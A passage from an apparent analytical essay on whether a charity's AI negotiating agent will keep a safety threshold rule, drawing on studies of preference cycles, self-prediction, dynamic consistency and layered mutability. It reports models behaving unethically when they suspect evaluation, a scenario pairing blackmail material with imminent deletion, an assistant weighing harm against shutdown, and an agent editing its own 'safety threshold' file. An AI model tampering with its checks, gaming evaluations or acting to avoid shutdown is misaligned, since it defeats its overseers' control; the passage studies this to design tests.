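The remaining experiment tested preferences directly. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 50 random sets of six cards from the card game Dominion and asked which card they would rather have in every pair within each set. They then looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

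Lucassen and colleagues cautiously conclude that both risk factors increased from the weaker model to the stronger one. They tested only two models, both now far behind the best systems. A preference between cards is also only a means of winning a game, so removing cycles from it is very different from giving up a value. The threshold rule would survive the removal of cycles because it ranks eligible characters by score and puts all the others last, which creates no cycle as long as the probabilities and scores stay fixed. The pressure to change τ comes from higher-scoring characters that narrowly miss the threshold, which the experiment did not test.

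### The agent's forecast of itself

More recent evidence suggests that how a model treats its own rules depends partly on what kind of agent it takes itself to be. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* argues that language models have no utility function underneath their predictions, and that an agent built on such a model acts by predicting its own behaviour. The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, believing "I grab that glass of water" leads to the grabbing. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions, such as being hydrated.

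By this definition, keeping the threshold τ is a goal for the charity's agent only if the agent expects to keep it. Expecting to keep it or to break it can be self-fulfilling. An agent that predicts it will respect τ writes text in which it does so, which makes the prediction more certain. An agent that sees itself as the kind of AI that escapes its restrictions may confirm that view in the same way.

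The essay discusses tests in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized that a scenario was artificial. It still behaved unethically in about a quarter of the cases where it thought it was being evaluated. When it took the situation for a puzzle or a simulation, it might conclude that bad behaviour was expected. When it suspected a trap, it avoided the bait. In one case it remarked that blackmail material and an imminent deletion fitted the scenario perfectly. The essay interprets this behaviour as the model continuing the most coherent story. If so, an agent that finds an open file named "safety threshold" beside a note about missed savings targets might edit the file simply because tampering is what happens next in such stories.

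In another experiment the essay describes, an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful action and a shutdown that would end its work towards a goal. Changing the description of the assistant's identity in its instructions affected its choices about as much as changing the goal. This is encouraging for a rule that works through characters, because the charity controls the description. But it also means a few careless sentences in the instructions could undo a carefully chosen threshold.

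Whether an agent keeps the rule also depends on what it expects its later selves to do. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent as a series of selves at different times, and calls it dynamically consistent if the later selves endorse the earlier ones' plans and carry them out. Suppose that the charity's agent loses 2 points in each negotiation by keeping the threshold τ, and hopes to earn the suppliers' trust over ten years. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if the agent expects its later selves to keep the threshold too. Otherwise it will lose the points without ever earning the trust, so it may as well abandon the threshold today. The essay suggests that an identity, which here might be "I am a negotiator who works within the threshold", can act as a fence that the successive selves agree not to cross. A reader of the essay adds that a consistent self-image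 makes it easier for an agent to plan around its own future.

The rule can weaken if the text that maintains it changes. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides the changeable parts of a long-running agent into five layers: pretraining, post-training, the agent's account of itself, its memory, and later changes to the model's weights. The agent is harder to govern when these layers change quickly, strongly affect one another and are difficult to restore. Locking the file that contains τ protects none of them. For example, a note in the agent's memory that pressure worked well last month could raise the schemer's probability from 0.04 to 0.06, and the schemer would then pass the threshold even though τ had not changed.

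The charity can test some of this before it relies on the agent. It could run practice negotiations with a working copy of the settings file within the agent's reach, make the savings from a lower threshold obvious, and count how often the agent edits the file under several descriptions of who it is. It should also compare the agent's memory and the characters' probabilities before and after each run. Gemini's behaviour is a reason to treat the results with caution. An agent that recognizes the exercise may leave the file alone only because it suspects a trap, or change it only because it thinks the story calls for it.
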